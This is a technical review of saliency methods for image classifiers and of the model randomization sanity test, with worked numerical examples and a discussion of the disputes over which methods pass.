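# Custom classification tasks for testing whether saliency methods distinguish trained from untrained models

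## Saliency maps and the comparison with an untrained network

A saliency method takes an image and an image classifier and returns a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region a score meant to show how much the classifier relied on it. Software usually draws the map as a heatmap over the image, and engineers use it to find faults in the classifier. For example, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A good saliency map for that classifier would give the snow high scores.

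Dozens of saliency methods exist, and their results differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Nobody knows the right map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers can't grade the methods directly.

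In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the model randomization test, which does not require knowing the correct map. It compares a method's map for a trained network with its map after some or all of the network's weights are reset to random values. A method passes if its map changes clearly and fails if it does not. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the images in the original test could by themselves cause a method to fail. They instead built custom classification tasks in which the designer knows which part of the image determines the label.

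### What an image classifier computes

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such grids. A classifier computes a score for each class from these numbers and outputs the class with the highest score.

Between its input and output, the network does simple arithmetic in layers. It multiplies values by numbers called weights and adds the products together. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this literature, many of the weights are arranged in filters, which are small grids, often three by three. The network lays each filter over every patch of the image in turn, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the results. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch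 matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply more filters to the feature maps.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows most of these steps. It sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Saliency methods differ mainly in how they treat the ReLU.

A network's weights start out random. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. An untrained network has the same architecture but still has its random initial weights. Its class scores are meaningless, but because it still computes them, a saliency method will return a map for it too.

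### Two maps from one small network

The gradient map is the oldest and plainest method here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of the class score $S_c$ with respect to each pixel of the image $x$:

$$M_c(x)=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The value at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. For display, they dropped the sign and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values. Some later papers call this map vanilla backpropagation, because software computes this rate by working backward from the score, layer by layer.

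Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed one step of that backward pass and named the result guided backpropagation. Write $z$ for the value that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ for the signal that reaches the ReLU on the way back. The two methods then send on

$$\text{gradient map: } \mathbf{1}[z>0]\,R \qquad\qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \mathbf{1}[z>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0]\,R$$

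where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both methods block the signal at a ReLU that was off. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal, which comes from units that push the score down. What comes out is no longer the derivative of anything; Springenberg and colleagues themselves call it an "imputed version" of a gradient.

A network with two input pixels and three ReLUs is enough to show the difference. Let the image be $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ and the class score be $S=2h_1-3h_2+h_3$.

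| Unit | Value entering the ReLU | Value leaving it | Weight to the score | Signal sent back, gradient map | Signal sent back, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+3x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| $h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is $2\cdot 3-3\cdot 1+0=3$. Each signal passes back through the first-layer weights to reach the pixels. In the gradient map, pixel one gets $2\cdot 1+(-3)(-1)=5$ and pixel two gets $2\cdot 1+(-3)\cdot 3=-7$. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score from 3 to 2.3, which matches the gradient of $-7$. In guided backpropagation, only $h_1$ contributes, and both pixels get 2.

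The gradient map is $(5,-7)$ and the guided backpropagation map is $(2,2)$. The class score is most sensitive to the second pixel, and increasing that pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation shows both pixels as equally bright and apparently in favour of the class. Wang and colleagues list this inability to identify negative influence as the method's clear drawback.

If the three weights into the score are instead $4$, $-1$ and $1$, the gradient map becomes $(5,1)$ and the guided map becomes $(4,4)$, which looks the same as before once rescaled for display. So a method can use a network's weights and still return the same picture for two different sets of them. This doesn't happen for every change of weights. With $-1$, $2$ and $1$, the signs of the first two weights flip, so $h_2$ gets through instead of $h_1$ and the guided map becomes $(-2,6)$.

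### The other methods

Gradient times input multiplies each value of the gradient map by the value of the same pixel in the input. This gives a cleaner picture, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with value 0 can never show up. If black is 0, the map of a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, to the real image $x$, then multiplies the average by $x-\bar{x}$. It is designed to capture features whose effect has levelled off. For example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at the baseline $x=0$ to 1 at $x=2$. The gradient at $x=2$ is 0, but integrated gradients assigns the full 1.

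Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and averages their saliency maps. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight $\alpha_k$, and the saliency map is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The saliency map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, so they also multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map to get a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM.

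### Why the map should depend on the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so Adebayo and colleagues argue that a saliency map used to debug a model should change when the weights do. An edge detector, a classical algorithm that traces sharp transitions in an image, does not meet this requirement. Its output can look like a convincing explanation of why a network classified an image as a bird, but it would be the same for any network.

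Their simplest illustration is a model with two input pixels and no ReLU, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$. Suppose only the first pixel determines the label and training has arrived at the weights $(3,0)$. The gradient map is then also $(3,0)$, which correctly highlights only the first pixel. An untrained copy might have the weights, and therefore the map, $(-0.4,1.1)$. The two maps differ, so the gradient map passes the test.

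For gradient times input, the verdict depends on the picture. With both pixels lit, $x=(1,1)$, the maps are again $(3,0)$ and $(-0.4,1.1)$, a clear pass. With only the first pixel lit, $x=(1,0)$, they are $(3,0)$ and $(-0.4,0)$. Drop the signs and rescale, as most displays do, and they are identical. Same method, same two models, and now it fails. (Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same values in this model. Adebayo and colleagues print half of them for the linear case, but that must be a slip, since the method's attributions have to add up to the change in the score.)

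### Three questions that are easy to run together

The randomization test measures whether the saliency map changes with the model's weights. Whether the map marks what the model uses and whether it helps a person find a fault are separate questions that the test does not answer. People often treat an answer to one of these three questions as an answer to all of them.

Recent studies still use the test for the narrow purpose. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, Grad-CAM maps of a trained network had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the maps obtained after randomizing only the final classifier, and of 0.15 to 0.18 once the randomization reached the middle and early layers. For SmoothGrad maps, the correlation was 0.75 and then 0.81 while the randomization covered only the top of the network, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 when it went deeper. This is a sensible reason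 to be warier of the SmoothGrad maps, but not a reason to trust the Grad-CAM maps, because a method that filled the map with random noise, using the weights as the seed, would also pass the test perfectly.

It is much harder to tell whether a map marks what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical evaluation because they found no experiment that could show whether the method had gone wrong or the model really did rely on something odd when a map pointed at it. Comparing maps with human judgement does not solve this problem. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that the brightest point of Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, against 88.8% for points that other radiologists picked. The maps may be poor,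 or they may be accurate maps of a network that relied on other parts of the image.

In the same study, Grad-CAM passed the randomization test but added little to the detection of wrong decisions. After the final layer was randomized, the maps' average correlation with the originals was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for a second model of a different type. Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether the maps could flag wrong decisions, using 303,768 decisions per model. They took an error detector that relied on the model's confidence and added a measure of how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. This raised the detector's area under the curve, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by at most 0.011. They tested only this one summary of the maps and ran no trial with doctors, so the result doesn't show whether a radiologist could make use of the maps.

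Studies with people are not encouraging either. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) showed participants saliency maps and predictions from models with deliberate faults. When the model had learned to rely on the background, participants were unsure about its reliability but did not reject it outright. For the other three faults, participants relied on the model's predictions rather than the maps to notice the problem, according to the summary in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). One of those faults was a randomized top layer, which is the change that the randomization test checks for.

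However, Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the 2018 test, helped non-experts pick the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions. The findings may be compatible, since two networks can differ in more than their weights, but they give some reason to doubt that a method that fails the test is useless to everyone.

### A digit alone in the picture

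The first of the three questions requires only comparing two maps, but Yona and Greenfeld argue that even this comparison can mislead. They write $S(x;M)$ for the map that method $S$ gives for image $x$ and model $M$. Let $x$ come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each alone on an empty background. Let $M$ be a network trained to read the digits and $M'$ an untrained one.

The correct map for $M$ presumably highlights the digit, since the picture contains nothing else. The untrained network has not learned to recognize digits, but its random filters still respond mostly where there are strokes, so a faithful map of $M'$ could highlight the digit too. Then $S(x;M)\approx S(x;M')$, and the method fails the test even though it described both networks correctly.

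The test assumes that the trained and untrained networks rely on different parts of the image. That may well be false when the image contains only a digit, as in MNIST, so similar maps could mean either that the method ignored the weights or that the image contained nothing else to mark. Yona and Greenfeld call MNIST an extreme case but suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, where a single centred object usually matches the label. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an image with a second object that an untrained network would also respond to but that a correct map of the trained network would not highlight.

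## The original test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet

Adebayo and colleagues ran their test on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in place of MNIST's digits. Images in both of these datasets show a single item on an empty background, the kind of image that Yona and Greenfeld object to.

For ImageNet, the original test used Inception v3, a pretrained convolutional network that has the correct class among its five highest scores for 93.9% of test images. For the smaller MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, it used a convolutional network with two layers of filters and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a network without filters in which every unit has its own weight for every value in the layer below. Their test accuracies were 99.2% and 98.7%, respectively. High accuracy matters because a badly trained network would resemble an untrained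 one.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Cascading randomization resets a network's weights to random values from the top down, starting with the layer that computes the class scores and adding the layer below at each step until no learned weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues computed a new saliency map after every step. In Inception v3 they took 17 steps, resetting the class-score layer first, then eleven blocks that each combine filters of several sizes, then five plain convolutional layers. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

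Only the last step compares a trained network with a fully untrained one. The earlier steps show which layers a map depends on. After the first step, for instance, the class scores are meaningless, but every filter still has its trained weights. As a further check, they reset each layer on its own, leaving all the others trained.

They also ran a label-shuffling test, which they call the data randomization test, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST only. They shuffled the training labels instead of scrambling the weights, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained the same architecture until it classified more than 95% of the training images correctly. A network can only do that by memorizing the images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

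"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared pairs of maps by eye and by rank correlation, computed once with the signs of the values and once without. On ImageNet it added two scores from image processing. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. The other is the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map. The paper set no threshold for passing.

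### The results by method

| Method | Map after randomizing the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change at any step | Changes visibly, but still gives most of the digit positive values | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change at any step | – | Fail |
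| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Signs change, digit stays visible | None |

Guided backpropagation failed the test on every architecture and dataset. It also failed on an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age, where its maps for a trained Inception v4 network and one with completely random weights were "virtually indistinguishable". Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical result, published the same year, that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

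Guided Grad-CAM's failure is stranger, because the method multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map changed when the weights did, so the product should have changed too. An anonymous reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures in the submitted version matched the guided backpropagation pictures pixel for pixel, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, and suspected a mistake. The published paper still reports that Guided Grad-CAM fails the test, but this is the least secure result in the table.

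Grad-CAM's pass was also imperfect, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed at the top of the plot, next to those of the two methods that failed. If SSIM had been the only score, Grad-CAM would have failed too.

Adebayo and colleagues print an example in which the shape of a junco, a small bird, is still visible in the integrated gradients map after they randomized several blocks. Yet the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers. On Inception v3, the signed curves for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient map coincide, so by that score the three methods are equally sensitive to the weights. They differ in how their maps look and in how the maps compare when the signs are ignored.

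The difference comes from multiplying by the image, which the test does not randomize. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network and multiplied one image by each of two random vectors, which stood in for gradients. They concluded that the structure of the image dominates the product, especially when most of the image is zero, as it is in MNIST.

### Why the maps look like edge drawings

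The output of an edge detector looks strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, and by SSIM the most similar ones came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues traced the likeness to the filters, using about the smallest convolutional network possible. It lays one three-by-three filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU, and adds up all the results. Write $a$ for the pattern of ReLUs that are on (1) or off (0). The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is then

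$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i-k,\,j-m}\,w_{km}$$

The gradient at each pixel is the sum of the filter weights from the units around it that are on. (The signs in the subscripts depend on how the filter is numbered.) In a flat part of the image, all units get the same input, so they are all on or all off. The gradient is therefore constant there and can vary only near an edge.

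A single row of pixels is enough to show this, for example $1,1,1,1,3,3,3,3$ with the filter $(-1,-1,1)$. In the flat stretches a unit gets $-1$ or $-3$ and is off. Only the unit centred on the fourth pixel is on, with $-1-1+3=1$, so the gradient is $-1,-1,1$ at pixels three to five and 0 elsewhere. Flipping the sign of every weight gives the filter $(1,1,-1)$. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is then 1 everywhere except at the same three pixels, where it is $0,0,2$. Both maps mark the step from dark to light, even though the two networks have opposite weights. This doesn't happen for every filter. With $(1,1,1)$, all units are on and the map is flat.

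Two reviewers were unconvinced that this counts against the methods. One pointed out that a single convolutional layer is partly an edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly. The other thought the likeness unsurprising, since neural networks do process edges and shapes. Both objections seem right. The derivation explains why maps of different networks can look alike, but it doesn't show whether the maps are wrong.

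Adebayo and colleagues still argue that every saliency method is insensitive to some changes to the model or the data. Users should therefore reject a method, they conclude, if their task depends on a change it is insensitive to. By this rule, methods that fail the randomization test are unsuitable for debugging, finding outliers in the data, or explaining what relationship between images and labels the model has learned. The rule seems sound, but applying it this way assumes that a method insensitive to the weights on these images is insensitive to them in general. The later custom tasks put that assumption in doubt.

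Adebayo and colleagues note that an untrained network already holds a non-trivial representation of the image, because its architecture shapes what it responds to. Other researchers had fitted randomly initialized networks to a single image and used them to remove noise or fill in missing parts, with no other training data. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop version of the paper, cites a more direct example in which features from an untrained convolutional network were good enough to classify MNIST digits with an error of 2%. So a map that ignores the weights may still carry information about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues would accept such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is sufficient.

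### Signs and black pixels

The workshop version made a broader claim than the final paper. It reported that random and trained networks give similar explanations, both visually and by rank correlation. It made no exception for any method, although the gradient map changed most. It took absolute values and then averaged the rank correlation over 200 images from each dataset.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, objected to the workshop paper's claim. They repeated the experiment for their own method with a convolutional network and 50 MNIST images (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). When they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation fell to 0.0 as they randomized the network. They argued that the workshop paper's high correlations came from dropping the signs and counting the black pixels.

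Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a value of exactly 0, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so maps of it from any two networks agree on most pixels. For example, in a ten-pixel image with eight black pixels, one map might give the two lit pixels the values 1 and 2, while another gives them 2 and 1. The rank correlation between the maps is −1 on the lit pixels alone, but 0.98 over all ten pixels. For longer random vectors, Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation above 0.8 when only half of the entries were shared zeros.

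They then kept the absolute values but counted only the lit pixels. The correlation dropped sharply once they reset the output layer, then levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why it did not reach zero, they multiplied images by random numbers and compared the products, which had an average correlation of 0.424. The correlation that remained after randomization was therefore about what the shared image produces by itself.

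For a method that multiplies by the image, the right baseline is noise multiplied by the image, which already gives a similarity of 0.42 on the lit pixels of MNIST. Adebayo and colleagues instead calibrated their scores by comparing real maps with pure noise. They found similarities of about zero on all four measures, which makes any score well above zero look meaningful.

The maps also changed when Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative values separately. Parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The trained network's maps marked whole strokes, while those of the randomized networks looked disjointed. The sum of the values in each map, which equals the change in score from the baseline, also shrank towards zero. Ordinary displays hide this shrinkage because they rescale each map.

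Their reply covers one method on one dataset, and they say it does not show that any method is trustworthy. But it changed the final paper, which reports the signed rank correlation, shows maps in two colours, and no longer claims that all the methods are insensitive. The paper still warns that an analyst looking at an integrated gradients map of a network trained on shuffled labels could mistake it for a legitimate one. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the numbers in an integrated gradients map do depend on the weights, but the picture most people would look at hardly shows this.

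### The same test on text

If multiplying by the image causes the problem, removing that factor should help. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). They ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $x-\bar{x}$, and randomized the network from the top down, ten times per layer. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM with the original was almost half of what it was with the factor. Other methods that normally multiply by the input showed the same effect. Guided backpropagation has no such factor to remove, so this fix doesn't apply to it.

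Kokhlikyan and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive from negative sentences in SST2, a collection of film reviews, and computed a score for each word or part of a word. Integrated gradients was sensitive to the weights with or without the factor. After randomization, the median cosine similarity between the old and new scores, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, was close to zero. They concluded that findings on images do not carry over directly to text.

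Their explanation is that BERT represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. To get one score per piece, they add up the scores of these numbers, and positive and negative scores cancel out. Such a list also has no visible outline that could survive in the map.

The contrast between images and text is visible in the maps, but it partly reflects the choice of score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured images mainly by SSIM and text mainly by cosine similarity. They also computed rank correlation, which was close to zero for both images and text, with or without the input factor. By that measure, integrated gradients passes on both. The study therefore gives good evidence that the input factor carries the image into the map, but weaker evidence that the verdict should differ between images and text.

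### The test in 2026

Researchers still run the test on standard images, mostly to vet new methods. One of the clearest failures is recent. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), Zimmermann and Loho rewrite a trained network as the difference of two networks whose weights are never negative, and build several saliency methods on top. One of them, SplitLRP, starts from the class score and passes it backward, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. They randomized the last three layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and compared the maps before and after:

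| Method | Signed rank correlation | HOG similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| Gradient map | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Deconvolution is an older method related to guided backpropagation. With the last three layers gone, SplitLRP's maps barely changed by rank correlation, but by SSIM they changed more than those of integrated gradients.

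Zimmermann and Loho blame the method. They argue that without negative weights, no terms cancel, so the gradients grow enormously as they propagate backward and changes in the last layers have little effect. This is plausible and fits their finding that the version taken at a later layer did slightly better. Their experiment is also milder than a comparison with an untrained network, because all the convolutional layers kept their trained weights.

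They mention published objections to top-down randomization but do not discuss whether the images could have affected the result. They used ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an outline drawn around each labelled object, because some of their other measurements needed outlines. ImageNet-S leaves out classes that nobody can outline, such as bookshop. The remaining images are the ones in which a trained and an untrained network are likely to respond to the same thing.

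Other recent studies made similar choices. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies cascading randomization to 565 ImageNet-S images. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) resets ten randomly chosen layers and compares maps on photographs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, 32 at a time.

A method can still pass the test on such images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran it on 100 ImageNet photographs because the paper's maps looked so much like edge drawings that the method might only have been detecting edges. After full randomization, the new maps had a correlation of 0.28 with the originals, and the regions selected by the two overlapped by only 4%. Even on a photograph of one object, a clear change like this shows that the map depends on the weights.

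The choice of score can also change whether a method appears to pass the test, as it did for Grad-CAM in 2018. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, reports a map whose cosine similarity with its randomized counterpart was 0.963, which looks like a failure. But the top tenth of the image regions overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass.

Surveys have summarized the 2018 results in tables. Sarpong and Commey repeat the verdict on guided backpropagation and call it one of the strongest empirical criticisms of the method. They also cite Adebayo and colleagues when they mark integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite the same paper to say that integrated gradients fails on images. The original paper reached no clear verdict on these methods, so each reading comes from picking one of its scores.

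Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency methods. One item is to report a weight-randomization or label-shuffling test. They warn that the outcome depends on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset, but the item includes no advice on which images to use. They discuss task design only for a different kind of evaluation, in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data and check whether a method finds it. They note that the task in such an evaluation has to match the fault the researchers want to detect.

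## What an untrained network shows on an ordinary photograph

Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the original test rests on the idea that an untrained network responds mostly to the object in the picture. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves a stronger result for guided backpropagation. If an untrained network has enough filters, its guided backpropagation map is approximately the image itself, while its gradient map is noise.

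### Why random filters give back the image

The proof starts from a small network with one layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a dense layer, in which each class score has a separate weight for every value below it. Write $y_j$ for the $j$-th patch of the image, as a list of pixel values, $w_i$ for the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij}$ for the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the class score. The score is

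$$S=\sum_j\sum_i V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y_j)$$

Every filter value and every $V_{ij}$ is an independent random draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

On the way back, each patch receives a sum of filters:

$$\text{gradient map: }\sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,V_{ij}\,w_i$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation: }\sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\,\max(V_{ij},0)\,w_i$$

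Both sums include only the filters that respond positively to the patch. Split each of these filters into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. Whether a filter responds depends only on the part along the patch. The parts at right angles still point every which way, so they average to zero. The parts along the patch are all positive, so they don't. Counting the filters that are off as zero, the average is

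$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert y\rVert$ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. So random filters average to a multiple of the patch once the ReLU has removed those that do not respond.

The two methods differ in the backward weights. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, and $\max(V,0)$ has an average of $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages multiply, and the $N$ filters add up to about

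$$\frac{Nc^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

In the gradient map, the backward weights keep their signs and average to zero, so the patch cancels out. The remaining random scatter grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, while the copy of the patch in guided backpropagation grows with $N$.

The last step puts the overlapping patches back in place and adds them together. Each patch contributes the values of its pixels divided by the length of the patch. If all patches have the same length, the total is proportional to the image. Lengths vary in a real photograph, so dark areas come out brighter relative to the rest than they were in the original. An entirely black patch contributes nothing because no filter responds to it. For an MNIST digit, the guided backpropagation map of an untrained network is therefore roughly a picture of the digit.

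### A patch of two pixels

A patch with two pixels, $y=(3,1)$, is enough to see the effect. For filters, take the twelve pairs of whole numbers with length 5, such as $(3,4)$ and $(-5,0)$, which cover all directions fairly evenly. Six of them respond to the patch:

| Filter | Response to the patch | Weight to class A | Weight to class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 15 | −1 | +1 |
| (4, 3) | 15 | +1 | −1 |
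| (4, −3) | 9 | +1 | −1 |
| (3, 4) | 13 | +1 | +1 |
| (3, −4) | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | −1 | −1 |

The six filters average about $(3.2,\,0.8)$, which is close to the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up only the filters with weight +1, giving $(11,4)$ for class A and $(11,0)$ for class B. Both maps are bright at the first pixel and dim at the second, like the patch. The gradient map also subtracts the filters with weight −1, giving $(3,3)$ for class A and $(3,-5)$ for class B, which resemble neither the patch nor each other.

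Six active filters are too few to give a reliable result. If the filters with positive weights had been $(4,3)$, $(3,4)$ and $(0,5)$, the guided backpropagation map would have been $(7,12)$, with the wrong pixel brighter. Larger patches need more filters. For $3 \times 3$ colour filters, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

The result therefore depends on local connections. In a fully connected network, which has no filters, each unit takes the whole image as input, so its "patch" has many thousands of values. Nie and colleagues tested both kinds of untrained network on a photograph of a tabby cat. With 256 filters of seven by seven pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat, but the gradient map was noise. With 4,096 fully connected units, both maps were noise. Even 70,000 fully connected units, on a photograph shrunk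 to 64 by 64 pixels, did worse than 64 filters.

Depth makes little difference. In an untrained VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and three dense ones, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph. Deconvolution did too. It also keeps only positive backward signals, but it ignores whether a ReLU was on. In the small network, deconvolution had given noise because the signals from filters that respond to a patch and those that do not cancel out. VGG-16 also has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window and so mostly select units that were on.

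### What training changes

After training, the filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky falls into what Nie and colleagues call a "dead zone", where the ReLUs are off and nothing passes back to the pixels. Later convolutional layers drop more patches. The guided backpropagation map of a trained network is therefore the image with some patches missing.

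To find out which layers are responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the layers above it random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained weights reached the start of the fifth and last convolutional block, loading further layers hardly changed the map, and it made little difference whether the dense layers had trained or random weights.

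Nie and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time and kept the others trained. Randomizing the first layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a layer in the third block gave a clean map that kept much of the background, and randomizing one in the fifth block gave a clean map without background. The earlier convolutional layers therefore matter more to the map than the later ones. They judged these results by eye on a few images, but the differences they describe are large.

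Cascading randomization starts with the layers that matter least to guided backpropagation, so the map predictably survives the first steps. Once the convolutional layers are random too, the map should change from highlighting parts of the image to highlighting all of it, but Adebayo and colleagues reported no change even then. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) repeated the test, got different maps, and confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers. The bug probably also explains the odd Guided Grad-CAM result that the reviewer had noticed. Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights, mainly those of the convolutional layers.

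*FedXCrop* checked SmoothGrad on 40 images of apple leaves, and the map stayed close to the original only while the layers further down still had their trained weights. This result is not evidence of image structure alone, so the paper's conclusion that low-level image structure determines much of the map, independently of what the classifier learned, also needs correcting.

### The same map for every class

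Because the dense layers turn features into class scores, a map that hardly depends on those layers can hardly depend on the class. Nie and colleagues argue that propagating backward from any unit in the first dense layer of VGG-16 gives nearly the same map, so it doesn't matter how those units are weighted for a given class. Their evidence is that two randomly chosen units have similar histograms of weights. This is weak evidence, because two units can have the same weights in a different order and respond to different things.

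Their measurement is more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet test images, they picked two classes at random, computed a map for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution (they plotted the averages but didn't give the numbers). They also made a very slight change to a photograph of a panda that led the trained network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but had almost no effect on the guided backpropagation map.

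The gradient map had the larger average distance in an untrained VGG-16 too, so a class-specific map can be pure noise.

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a larger family of methods that replace the gradient with another rule for passing a signal backward. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the class score in the same way as SplitLRP. A popular version counts only positive contributions, so at each layer it multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, multiplying by a long product of such matrices makes every input point in the same direction.

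For example, suppose a layer turns $(a,b)$ into $(2a+b,\;a+2b)$, and the signal at the top is $(1,0)$ for one class and $(0,1)$ for another. After one layer, the signals are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. After three, they are $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$, which look nearly the same once rescaled for display. After enough layers, the choice of class has almost no effect on the rescaled signal.

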